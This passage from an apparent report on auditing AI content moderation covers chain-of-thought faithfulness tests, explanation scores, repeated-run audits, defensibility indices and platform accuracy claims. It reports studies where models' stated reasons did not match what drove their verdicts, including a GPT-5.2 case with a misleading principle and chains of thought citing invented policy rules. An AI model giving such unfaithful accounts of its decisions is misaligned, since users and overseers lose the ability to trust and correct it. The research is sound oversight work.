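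The percentages also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged, so a single faithfulness rate means little without the judging method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young got 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 94.8% with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models. Chen and colleagues had found 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for part of the difference from the earlier study, but not for the difference between Young's two methods, which judged the same answers. The keyword rules counted any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it.

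### Changing the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the model's reasoning while leaving the question unchanged. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates this with a sum in which someone has five apples and buys three more. The experimenter changes the three to a seven in the model's reasoning and lets it continue. If the model still answers 8, it has ignored the altered step, and if it answers 12, it has used it. It may also correct the discrepancy.

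In the tablets example, a tester could replace "the author is offering the tablets for sale" with "the author is warning people about the tablets" in the model's stated reasons and see whether the model still ends with "remove". If it does, the verdict probably did not depend on the original sentence.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) report in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that editing a model's stated reasoning to see whether its answer changes makes models look somewhat more faithful than they are. They gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required it to look up a chain of two to six facts about made-up words. When they edited a step in the text, the final answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text alone and changed the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. At the words that stated a step, they inserted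 activations from a run in which that step had a different result. The answer changed as predicted in only 76.9% of these cases.

The model can reread an edited step, so its answer may follow the edit even if the original answer did not depend on that step. The result of a text-editing test is therefore best treated as an upper bound on how much the original answer depended on the step. The weaker Qwen3-1.7B did worse on the internal test, scoring 54.8% overall and 29.7% on the longest puzzles. These are tiny models and artificial tasks.

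Even when some of the reasoning affects the answer, readers have trouble telling which part. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems. At each step of a solution, they had the model finish from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, two remarks about a possible error looked almost alike. The first didn't change the chance of reaching that answer, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

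Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Special training helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers but much less on those with right ones. Someone reading a chain of thought about the tablets may face the same difficulty. The remarks about the price, the station and the hospital all look relevant, and the reader can't tell from the text which of them determined the verdict.

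Reasoning can also stay nearly the same while the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two pieces of reasoning in these pairs were 96% as similar to each other as those in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed when its answer did. A model's stated reasoning is weak evidence for its verdict if nearly the same text can precede both "remove" and "keep".

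### Predicting the next verdict

The tests so far look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether explanations are useful for predicting what a model will do. They showed a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer. The predictor then had to guess the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

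gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across the 18 models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. The conclusions held when Mayne and colleagues used chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

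However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it steered into the men. Either answer would look principled on its own, so only comparing the two reveals that the stated principle did not determine the model's choice.

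Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they weigh the facts that matter most to a task. Most misleading explanations did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. In an income prediction task, they were more common when education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not when sex, race or age did.

Their questions came from health, business and ethics datasets, and none concerned moderation, but a platform could run the same test. Reviewers would see the model's verdict and reason for the post about the tablets, then predict its verdict on the same post without the price. If the stated reason is that a price makes the post an offer, most reviewers would predict "keep". If the model still removes the post, the stated reason was incomplete or false.

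### Reasons that refer to a policy

Moderation poses a difficulty that exam questions don't, because the reason has to refer to a particular written rule. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' chains of thought can include invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. The reasoning about the tablets could therefore mention a ban on "drug-related imagery" that appears nowhere in the platform's rules.

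OpenAI did not train the chains of thought directly, because it wants developers to be able to see how the models reason about a policy. Training a model to produce tidy reasoning could make that reasoning less revealing. But the text is therefore unrefined, and a platform that copies it into a message to a user may cite a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens.

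A model can also get the verdict right while misunderstanding the rule. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RuleSafe-VL* by scoring the steps between the rule and the verdict. They broke down the public policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and 92 relations between them. For example, an exception for raising awareness may override a ban on graphic images. Ten models then had to identify which rules applied to a combination of image and text, how those rules related to each other, and whether there was enough information to decide. If there wasn't, the models received the missing context and had to reach a verdict.

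The models had most trouble with the relations between rules. The best scored 64.8 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the different answer categories, and some specialised safety models scored below 7. The best score for judging whether there was enough information to decide was 64.5. Lu and colleagues tested only nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, but the second result is directly relevant to the youth worker's case. A model given only the photograph and the caption might be right to answer that the purpose of the post is unclear. If it fails to recognise this, it will return a verdict anyway, and its stated reason won't indicate what information was missing.

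### HateXScore

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, propose a way to score explanations of hate speech verdicts automatically. The score has four components, each between 0 and 1:

- *Conclusion* is 1 if the explanation states whether the text is hateful.
- *Quotation* measures whether the words quoted from the post affected the verdict. The software hides them and checks how far the model's estimated probability of hate speech moves. For a "hateful" verdict, the component equals the size of this change. For a "not hateful" verdict, it equals 1 minus the change.
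- *Group* is 1 if the explanation names a protected group from a list, which the platform can adapt to its own policy.
- *Consistency* is 1 if the other parts fit the verdict. A "hateful" verdict needs a quotation score of at least 0.3 and a named group, while a "not hateful" verdict should have neither.

The total is the average of the four components. Suppose a model calls a post hateful with a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.2 when the software hides the quoted insult. The quotation component is the difference, 0.7. If the explanation also states its conclusion and names the group, the total is (1 + 0.7 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.93.

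The quotation component tests explanation in the strict sense, meaning an account of what influenced the verdict. The group component is closer to a test of justification, because hate speech rules usually require an attack on a protected group. The average mixes the two, so the separate scores are more informative.

Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. Good verdicts often came with poor quotations. On HateCheck, the small model Gemma-2B reached an F1 of 0.82 but a quotation score of only 0.10. Larger models did not reliably explain better. Between the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, accuracy on the dataset HateXplain rose from 0.31 to 0.57, while the quotation score rose only from 0.29 to 0.37.

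The reverse also occurred with GPT-4o, which had the highest HateXScore on all six datasets but the lowest F1 of the seven models on one of them, HASOC (0.32). A high HateXScore therefore doesn't mean that a model's verdicts agree with the labels. Sometimes the labels are wrong. One dataset labelled the post "hate white people" as not hateful, while Gemma-9B judged it hateful and its explanation scored a perfect 1.

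Hu and Lee tested whether the score could help find such errors by having three experts judge GPT-4o's explanations. Where the model and the dataset disagreed, the experts sided with the model 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time otherwise. The score is therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck. But the experts saw the model's verdict and explanation, so persuasive text may have influenced some of their judgements.

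HateXScore's formulas also put explanations for leaving a post up at a disadvantage. An explanation of a "not hateful" verdict fails the consistency check if it names a group and fails the group check if it doesn't, so it can never score above 0.75. Many wrongly removed posts, such as counterspeech, mention a group or quote an insult for good reason. For these posts, a platform most needs an explanation of why the post may stay up, which is the kind HateXScore is least suited to judge.

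### A thousand audits of the same post

Most of these checks use only one run of the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations by language models, objects to this because the same model can produce different outputs when run again, so a single output is not conclusive evidence of faithfulness.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) describes an experiment at Reddit that shows how much can change between runs. One model audits decisions about posts. It receives a post, the rules, earlier decisions and a proposed action, either "approve" or "remove". It writes out its reasoning, cites a rule and then grades how well the rules support the action. The lowest grade means they don't support it at all.

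O'Herlihy and Català picked 100 contested cases and ran the audit 1,000 times on each. They repeated this at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At the lowest setting, 0.1, the model's output should vary little. The table shows how often each case received its most common grade.

| Share of runs with the most common grade | Number of cases |
|---|---|
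| 95% or more | 27 |
| 80–95% | 23 |
| 60–80% | 27 |
| Below 60% | 23 |

Half of the cases showed moderate or high instability. In 44 of them, the auditing model found the action supported in some runs and unsupported in others, and the less common result appeared in at least a tenth of the runs. If the split is 60 to 40, two audits of the same decision will disagree 48% of the time, so a platform that stores only one audit of such a case has stored a result that is close to random.

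O'Herlihy and Català also report that the actions were perfectly stable, with 84,000 approvals, 16,000 removals and no changes. They conclude that reasoning can be unstable even when actions are not. But they gave the auditing model each action as a fixed part of its input, so running 84 proposed approvals and 16 proposed removals 1,000 times each had to produce these totals. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether the original verdicts were stable. Testing that would have required rerunning the model that made them.

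O'Herlihy and Català deliberately chose 50 cases whose grades had changed in earlier runs and 50 whose grades had not, so the figure of one half is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole either. They measured instability by the final grade, so two runs with quite different arguments would count as stable if they ended in the same grade.

They attribute most of the variation to ambiguous rules rather than chance. Cases chosen because their results had changed before remained about 1.5 to 1.6 times as variable as the others at every temperature. If the earlier changes had been pure chance, this difference should have disappeared. This suggests that some cases are inherently less stable than others, but it doesn't show that ambiguous rules are the cause, because a model may also give inconsistent answers on a case that an experienced moderator would find clear.

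### Checking the cited rule

A platform can ask the model to quote the rule it relies on and use ordinary software to search the policy for the quotation. This check takes little computing and catches a serious error, which is the model inventing or distorting a rule. If the quotation is missing, the platform can withhold the reason and send the case to a person. The software needs to search the version of the policy that was in the prompt, because an accurate quotation from last month's rules may not match today's.

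A match shows only that the cited rule exists. The rule may concern something else, an exception may override it, or the post may not meet its conditions. The model could quote the ban on drug sales word for word and still mistake the youth worker's warning for an offer. O'Herlihy and Català found that their own check, which compared the words of a citation with the rules, could detect made-up rules but could not determine whether a real rule covered the case. That requires comparing the meaning of the rule with the facts of the post, which is the task the model may have got wrong.

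Citations are more useful in aggregate than individually. In Majumdar and colleagues' comparison, the rank correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited each rule was 0.82 where their verdicts agreed and 0.58 where they disagreed. A platform could use such patterns to find rules that its models interpret differently.

Of the 177 rules in the policy, 40% were never cited by either model. Some of these rules may not have been relevant to the posts, but a platform should investigate if a rule it expects to come up often is never cited. The two researchers who often couldn't agree on which verdict was better also had only fair agreement on which model had used the policy better to support its verdict. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

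## What a verdict is checked against

To count a model's mistakes, someone must first decide what the right answers are. Few posts get three experienced reviewers, as the post about the blue tablets did. Platforms and researchers more often take the majority label of ordinary annotators, ask specialists, work out what the written rule allows, or look at which removals the platform reversed on appeal. A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which of these standards they use.

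### Majority labels

The simplest method is to have several people label the same item and keep the most common answer. In Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites, at least ten annotators judged each comment, and a comment counts as toxic if at least half of them called it that. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) reports that about 5.9% of 1.7 million comments meet this threshold.

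A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. A comment that five out of ten people call toxic is labeled toxic, while one that four call toxic is labeled harmless. A model that flags both is marked right on one and wrong on the other, although people were divided about both.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares language models' verdicts with the majority labels on Civil Comments. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, rated about 1.25 million comments and flagged 22.3% of them. It caught 65% of the comments that the majority called toxic, but also flagged 19% of the others. These rates imply that the majority agreed with about 22 of every 100 flags. Haiku applied its own standard of toxicity, so some of the gap probably comes from that standard being stricter. The majority labels alone aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from a stricter standard and how much from misread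 comments.

Meta uses a small version of this method to estimate how many of its removals were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of removed content as violating or not. A second person may check the label, and a third breaks the tie if the two disagree.

### Expert golden sets

A *golden set* is a collection of items with trusted labels, which a platform uses to measure both its reviewers and its models. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine et al., 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform builds one. Specialists in each policy area label the items. Pinterest uses software to find posts that least resemble those already in the set, so that it doesn't pay specialists to label near-duplicates. It freezes each version of the set and ties every label to a version of the policy, so that a label that was correct under an old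 rule isn't counted as an error when the rule changes.

Tian and colleagues measure how consistently people apply a rule with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two reviewers who each keep 90% of posts would agree on 82% by chance, so agreement on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Pinterest treats a low kappa as a sign that the rule is unclear or the training has failed. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the golden set, they probably share a misunderstanding of the rule.

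On adult content, the language models that Pinterest tested were about as good as one non-expert reviewer but worse than the specialists. A model can therefore be as good as a human reviewer and still have plenty of room for improvement.

Specialists disagree too. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure for handling disagreements among experts who grade AI answers. A senior expert settles the item, and the team uses the pattern of disagreements to improve the labelling instructions. Some disputes go to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The golden label for the hardest items may therefore be a majority vote among better-qualified people.

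*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a mental health study, had three experts review 101 texts on which golden labels and a language model's labels differed, without knowing which label was which. The experts split almost evenly between the two, and kappa between pairs of experts was 0.44, 0.16 and 0.11. The researchers picked only disputed texts, so this doesn't mean that half of all golden labels are wrong. But disputed items often determine which of two good models scores higher.

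The standard can also change while the content stays the same. At the end of 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, which altered how people labelled the samples.

### Derivation from the rule

Another approach checks the verdict against the text of the policy. A decision is *defensible* if someone can derive it from the written rules, even if they could also derive a different one. Two reviewers who disagree may both be right in this sense. Lu and colleagues allowed for this in their test by having experts mark each case as "decidable" or "underdetermined". They discarded cases that depended on account history or other private data. The tablets case would be excluded if only the youth worker's earlier posts show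 that the caption is a warning.

O'Herlihy and Català applied the idea to more than 193,000 past moderation decisions on Reddit. A model had made these decisions offline, and Reddit enforced none of them. The auditing model from their repeated-run experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded each one against Reddit's general rules and those of the particular community. The grades have three levels:

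- *Robustly defensible*: an explicit rule clearly authorises the action.
- *Plausibly defensible*: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
- *Indefensible*: no rule authorises it, the post complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on ideas that the rules don't contain.

The auditing model also answered whether the rules could support the opposite action. O'Herlihy and Català turn the answers into two percentages:

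Defensibility Index = decisions that are robustly or plausibly defensible / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions

The targets are a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. The table shows the results for a random sample of decisions and for a sample with extra contested cases.

| Measure | Random sample (26,902) | Contested sample (19,899) |
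|---|---|---|
| F1 against human decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Missed removals rated defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

O'Herlihy and Català call the gap between the first two rows the "Agreement Trap". Human moderators fill gaps in the rules with context and unwritten norms. A model that applies only the written rules will sometimes reach a different answer, which F1 counts as an error. In the contested sample, the model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times, but the auditor found the model's decision indefensible in only 1,311 of these cases. Agreement can also hide faults, since about 6% of decisions matched the human one although the auditor found no support for them in the rules.

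The most informative experiment used 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. The auditor judged the same decisions three times and was given a different amount of the rule text each time.

| Rules given to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
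| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Titles, short descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions, and it was largest for removals. With titles alone, the auditor judged that the rules could also support leaving the post up in 32.0% of removals. This fell to 10.2% with either longer version of the rules. A platform could use the same test to find which rules need a sentence of explanation, without waiting for users to complain.

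### What the 92.3% measures

The gap of 46.6 percentage points is much less impressive than it looks, because F1 and the Defensibility Index measure different things. The Defensibility Index counts every decision, including all the easy approvals, whereas F1 excludes posts that both the model and the moderator left up.

Suppose moderators remove 60 of 1,000 posts and a model removes 40, including 23 that the moderators also removed. The model's F1 score against the moderators' decisions is 46%, but the model and the moderators made the same decision on 946 posts, or about 95%. Both figures measure only how closely the model matches the moderators, so neither shows whether any decision was defensible.

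Comparing the Defensibility Index with the plain share of matching decisions is fairer. For the contested sample, the 6,760 disagreements imply that 66% of decisions matched, so the gap shrinks from 33 points to 21, which is still large enough to matter. The paper doesn't give the count needed to repeat the calculation for the random sample.

Approvals are also easier to defend than removals. A removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval only needs the absence of a clear violation, as O'Herlihy and Català point out when they explain the r/AskReddit results. A model that left every borderline post up could score very well. The 92.3% is hard to judge because the study doesn't report what a program that approves everything would have scored on the same posts.

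The Defensibility Index also doesn't measure whether a platform treats identical posts alike, which matters to the youth worker. An auditor could reasonably find that the price and the place of sale give "remove" some support under the drug-sales rule, and rate the removal plausibly defensible. It could give "keep" the same rating. If the platform removed this warning and left up an identical one from someone else, both decisions would raise the index.

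The Ambiguity Index counts a plainly wrong removal as ambiguous because the rules support the opposite action. In the random sample, it counted 86–90% of the indefensible decisions as ambiguous. Roughly a third of the measured ambiguity therefore consists of decisions the auditor considered errors, which rewriting the rules may not prevent.

### A model as judge

All these results depend on one language model's grades, which often changed when O'Herlihy and Català reran it on contested cases. In at least one part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both made the decisions and audited them. O'Herlihy and Català warn that an auditor may favour conclusions it would have reached itself, and leave a test with different models to future work.

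One of the four replies to the charge of circularity is that an auditor biased towards the deciding model would have produced a low Defensibility Index, whereas the index was high. This reasoning is backwards, because a biased auditor would find the model's decisions defensible and the index would be high.

The r/AskReddit experiment is a better reply. Changing the rules made a considerable difference, which should not have happened if the auditor had followed only its own preferences. So the auditor does respond to the text of the rules, but it could still misread them, or become more confident just because a longer text offers more to cite.

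O'Herlihy and Català also point out that when they ran the audit repeatedly, scores were less stable for the decisions the auditor called ambiguous. But the same auditor produces the scores, and its confidence that the rules support the opposite action is one of their main components, so some correlation is built in.

The remaining reply, a comparison with people, is the only one that brings in outside judgement. In a survey, 121 respondents rated 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. This is encouraging, but with only 30 cases the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. A rank correlation also compares only the order of the cases. The respondents could have considered far more decisions indefensible than the auditor did and still produced the same 0.66, so the survey can't confirm the figure of 92.3%.

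An adversarial test by O'Herlihy and Català gives some idea of what the auditor misses. Their checks caught 115 of 123 decisions that they had reversed, but only 54 of 77 that rested on spurious grounds. That leaves 23 missed, although another part of the paper counts 39. All 39 were approvals of posts that should have been removed.

### The proposed gate for automation

O'Herlihy and Català suggest using the two indices to decide where a model may act alone. Under their "Governance Gate", Reddit would automate enforcement only in communities with at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. People would handle the rest. In a simulation, 78.6% of past decisions passed the gate. Reddit has not deployed it.

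The paper states that the gate reduces the share of indefensible decisions from 5.66% to 2.72% and describes this as a 64.9% reduction in risk, but the share falls by only about 52%. The larger figure seems to measure the fall in the number of indefensible automated decisions. That number drops partly because the model makes fewer decisions, so a platform that automated nothing would achieve a 100% reduction. With a starting rate of about 6.1%, this calculation reproduces the risk reduction for every gate setting the paper lists.

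Even the 52% probably overstates the benefit, because O'Herlihy and Català chose the thresholds and measured the result on the same decisions. Excluding communities with many indefensible decisions will always leave a lower rate of them in the rest. This doesn't show whether the communities that pass would still do well the following month. In a community with only 25 audited decisions, two indefensible ones give an index of 92% and three give 88%, so a single grade can decide whether it passes.

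The gate also applies to whole communities rather than individual cases. If a community passes, a wrong removal there goes ahead without human review, however doubtful the case.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Appeals provide a standard with little extra work, because a platform that reverses a removal has usually admitted that something was wrong with the removal. However, according to the hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta also restores content when circumstances change, and some restorations correct errors it found without an appeal.

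A larger problem is that the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose that 1% of a million posts break a rule, and that a model catches 90% of the violations and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless posts.

| | Breaks a rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Left up | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model is right about 98.9% of all posts, yet 52% of its removals are wrong. Harmless posts outnumber violations 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless posts produces more wrong removals than correct ones. On a golden set with equal numbers of violations and harmless posts, almost 99% of the same model's removals would be correct.

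Now suppose that users appeal 10% of the wrongful removals and 2% of the correct ones, and that the reviewers make no mistakes. The platform receives 990 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. Its *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that it reverses, is 990 out of 1,170, or 85%. Successful appeals amount to 5% of all removals. A critic could quote the 85% and the platform the 5%, but the actual share of removals that were wrong is 52%.

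The overturn rate would match the true share of wrong removals if rightly and wrongly removed users appealed equally often and the reviews were perfect. There is little reason to expect equal appeal rates, since people who know they broke a rule have less to gain from appealing. If the platform made appeals easier and 30% of the wrongly removed users appealed, successful appeals would rise to 16% of removals with no change in the model. The 1,000 violations the model missed never appear in these appeals.

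TikTok's figures are a real counterpart to the 5%. In the third quarter of 2025, it removed about 204.5 million videos and reinstated 8.95 million (4.4%) after further review, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The reinstatements give a rough minimum for the number of wrong removals, if they were correct and the rules hadn't changed, but they don't measure how many users never asked for a review.

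Overall accuracy is no better as a summary. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that removed comments from Civil Comments if they contained certain words. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, compared with 94% for removing nothing, but it found only a third of the toxic comments.

The rarer the violations, the more the wrong removals matter. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how this affects Pinterest's estimates of how often users see forbidden content. If 0.1% of views go to violations and a model wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is harmless. The estimate would then be nearly twice the true figure. They give a correction that works if the platform knows the model's error rates:

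true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example above, the model flags 1.89% of posts, so the true share is (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives back the original 1%. People have to measure the error rates by checking a sample drawn in the same way as the one used for the estimate. Rates measured on a golden set full of difficult cases could make the corrected estimate less accurate than the uncorrected one.

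### Meta's accuracy claims

Meta does much better than the invented model. At the end of June 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. In 2025, Meta said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The level of error was similar then, with about one removal in ten wrong, but Meta was giving its mistakes as a share of all content rather than of removals.

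These averages mostly describe the kinds of content that Meta removes most. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose 95% of 300 million spam removals are correct, but only 60% of 5 million incitement removals are. The average is 94%, which barely reflects the poor result for incitement. Meta estimates the error separately for each area before adding up the mistakes, so it should be able to publish the separate figures.

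Meta's comparisons over time are harder to interpret. The company said its US enforcement mistakes halved in early 2025, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that it did not explain how it calculated this. Over the same period, spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. If "mistakes" means a count of wrong removals, removing half as much content could halve that count without any decision becoming more accurate.

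Meta reported in March 2026 that its language models caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams in early tests, with over 60% fewer mistakes. By November, its claim was broader and more modest. In a statement quoted by Dupré, Meta said the systems make on average "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more violations. Meta did not say in either case how many posts it tested or how it established the right answers.

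Even the word "mistakes" can be read in ways that give different results. Suppose human reviewers check 10,000 posts, half of which break a rule. They find 4,000 of the 5,000 violations and wrongly remove 500 harmless posts. A model that finds 10% more violations would find 4,400. The table shows how many harmless posts it would remove under three readings of the claim.

| Meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" | Harmless posts removed | Change from 500 |
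|---|---|---|
| 13% fewer wrong removals | 435 | −13% |
| Share of removals that are wrong is 13% lower | 471 | −6% |
| 13% fewer errors in total, including missed violations | 705 | +41% |

On the last reading, the reviewers make 1,500 errors and the model makes 1,305. The model misses only 600 violations, so its other 705 errors are wrong removals. Meta's wording suggests that it means wrong removals only, so this is probably not what happened, but the published sentence doesn't exclude it. The claim also doesn't cover the number of removals. If the error rate falls by 13% and the system removes twice as many posts, it will wrongly remove 74% more posts.

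It also matters which humans Meta means and who judged their decisions. Meta must have checked the reviewers' decisions against some other standard, because they would have made no mistakes if measured against themselves. A panel of specialists would be a demanding standard. A second round of ordinary reviewers would be less demanding and might favour the model, because Meta trained it on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). The model's decisions could then be counted as correct because it shares the reviewers' habits, including the bad ones.

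An average can also hide the languages and subjects in which the model does worse. Dupré reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that they shouldn't. This is testimony from a few insiders, and both it and Meta's figure could be true if the model does well on the large, easy categories.

To let outsiders assess the claim, Meta would have to publish four counts for both the model and the reviewers on the same posts: violations removed, violations missed, harmless posts removed and harmless posts left up. Wei and colleagues point out that anyone can calculate accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from these counts. Meta would also need to explain how it chose the posts, who decided the right answers, which version of the rules they used, and how often they disagreed. If the model could pass difficult posts to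 a person, the results should include those posts, because leaving them out would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Of these, missed violations take the most work to count, because people have to search through posts that stayed up, nearly all of them harmless. Wei and colleagues recommend grouping the posts by a classifier's score and labelling a random sample from each group. In their simulation, the best version of this method needed up to half as many labels as an ordinary random sample. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result.

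The test also has to be large. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of removals and the model in 8.7%, Meta would need to check nearly 8,000 removals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would need about as many again for each language or policy area where it wanted to show a gain of that size.

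## What a decision record must contain

The simplest record of moderation is an *event log*, a list of what the software did and when. An entry might contain a post's number, a hate speech score of 0.94, the word "removed" and the time, 09:12 on September 14, 2026. In a hypothetical case, a woman wrote the removed post, with the slur spelled out: "A man on the bus called me a (slur) and spat at me. The driver just watched. Where do I report this?" She appeals, and a reviewer opens the log.

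If the platform still has the post, the reviewer can read it and put it back. That settles her case, but the reviewer has made a new decision without reviewing the old one. The log doesn't show which rule the software applied, what it saw besides the post, or whether 0.94 was enough for removal without human review. The platform therefore can't tell whether the model misapplied a good rule or was given a bad one, so it doesn't know what to fix or how many other posts it has wrongly removed for the same reason.

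### Records made for review

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call an automated process *reviewable* if the organisation running it keeps the records that others need to assess single decisions and the process as a whole. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For a platform, that covers everything from choosing a model to answering an auditor. Problems often start outside the model, for instance in a bad assumption about how staff will use it, and an explanation of the model alone would not reveal them. A platform might also unintentionally leave gaps in its records, for example by logging the removal threshold for every post but not who chose it or on what evidence.

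For each decision, Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording the inputs, outputs, settings, software versions, times and any unusual events. They insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything. Reviewers can't find what matters in a mass of irrelevant data, and stored data can harm the people it describes. The woman's post, for example, may reveal her ethnicity or religion, and every extra copy could leak. They therefore want records to be relevant to whoever will ask for an account, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, but they leave the exact fields to others.

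### Reasons from the time of the decision

The idea of reviewability comes from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how a public body reached its decision rather than whether the decision was right. Since the US Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*, American courts have had to judge an agency's order on the grounds that the record shows the agency relied on when it made the order.

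The US Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) applied this rule to a programme that shielded about 700,000 people from deportation. The acting head of the department ended the programme in September 2017. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in her explanation, her successor offered new reasons. The Court refused to consider them, holding that the department could either elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision.

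Courts are less strict when they review each other's decisions. An appeal court may uphold a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out. Neither rule binds a private platform that reviews its own removals. A reviewer can consider any rule a post may break when deciding whether it should stay down, but needs the original grounds to find out whether the platform's process works.

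Language models make the second task harder because they produce reasons so easily. Months after a removal, a platform could ask a newer model why the post breaks the rules and receive a persuasive answer based on a clause that played no part in the removal. The platform should therefore store its reasons when it acts. If a reviewer later finds that the post breaks another rule, the platform can follow the Court's approach and make a new decision, with its own date, record and notice to the user.

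### One removal in full

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, defines what the record of a single decision has to achieve. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to do four things:

- *explain* why the decision-maker gave the item its status, such as "removed";
- *bound* that status, meaning work out what others may and may not conclude from it;
- *re-derive* the decision, or see exactly why that is impossible;
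- *challenge* it.

The record's account of the decision must also be true. Brandes asks for such a record only where neither looking at the item nor mechanically applying an agreed rule would settle the matter. Under this test, a slur that may be a quotation needs a full record. An event log is enough for other cases, such as an exact match with a known illegal image. This would spare platforms a great deal of work.

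A record for the woman's post could look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Full text of the post, as the model received it |
| Context supplied | None: no replies, earlier posts or profile |
| Reason for referral | A classifier found a listed slur but can't tell an insult from a quotation |
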